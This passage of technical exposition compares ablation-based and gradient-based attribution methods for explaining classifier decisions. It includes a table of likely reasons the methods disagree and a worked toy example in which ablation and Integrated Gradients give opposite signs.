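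Synthetic data with known answers make it possible to test methods without removing pixels. Gevaert and colleagues describe a test by Yang and Kim, who pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained networks to recognise either the object or the scene. The pasted object should matter more to the networks trained to recognise objects. But knowing where the object is doesn't show exactly what a network uses, because it may recognise the object by one corner or by the edge that the pasting left. Such tests are also tied to a particular dataset, which is why Gevaert and colleagues did not include this one.

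### Where the methods agree and where they part

Group ablation and gradient methods agree most when the model is nearly linear, like the one for film reviews, or when their maps have a similar resolution, like those of Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP. They disagree when several regions carry the same evidence, as with the zebras and the farmland. Changing the fill used for removed segments changes the ablation results but not Grad-CAM's, because Grad-CAM has no baseline.

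In their comparisons, Ancona, Gevaert, Klotz, Sakib and their colleagues did not test plain ablation of segments against gradient methods. They used single values, random combinations of superpixels, sliding windows and grid cells, so much of the disagreement they found may come from the difference in units.

A user can remove that difference by choosing one target, one baseline and one set of regions, and adding up the signed Integrated Gradients scores within each region. The remaining disagreements then have a narrower range of explanations:

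| Ablation score | Integrated Gradients, summed over the region | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Clearly positive | Another region carries the same evidence |
| Clearly positive | Positive but much smaller | The region counts mainly together with another |
| Negative | Positive | The region helps when little else is visible and hurts in the full picture |

The last pattern can arise in a simple model. Suppose the output is a − 1.5 × a × b, and both groups equal 1 when present. Removing a from the full picture raises the output from −0.5 to 0, so its ablation score is −0.5. Integrated Gradients gives a score of +0.25, because increasing a raises the output along the first two thirds of the path.

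These readings are hypotheses, and the user can test them by joint ablation.
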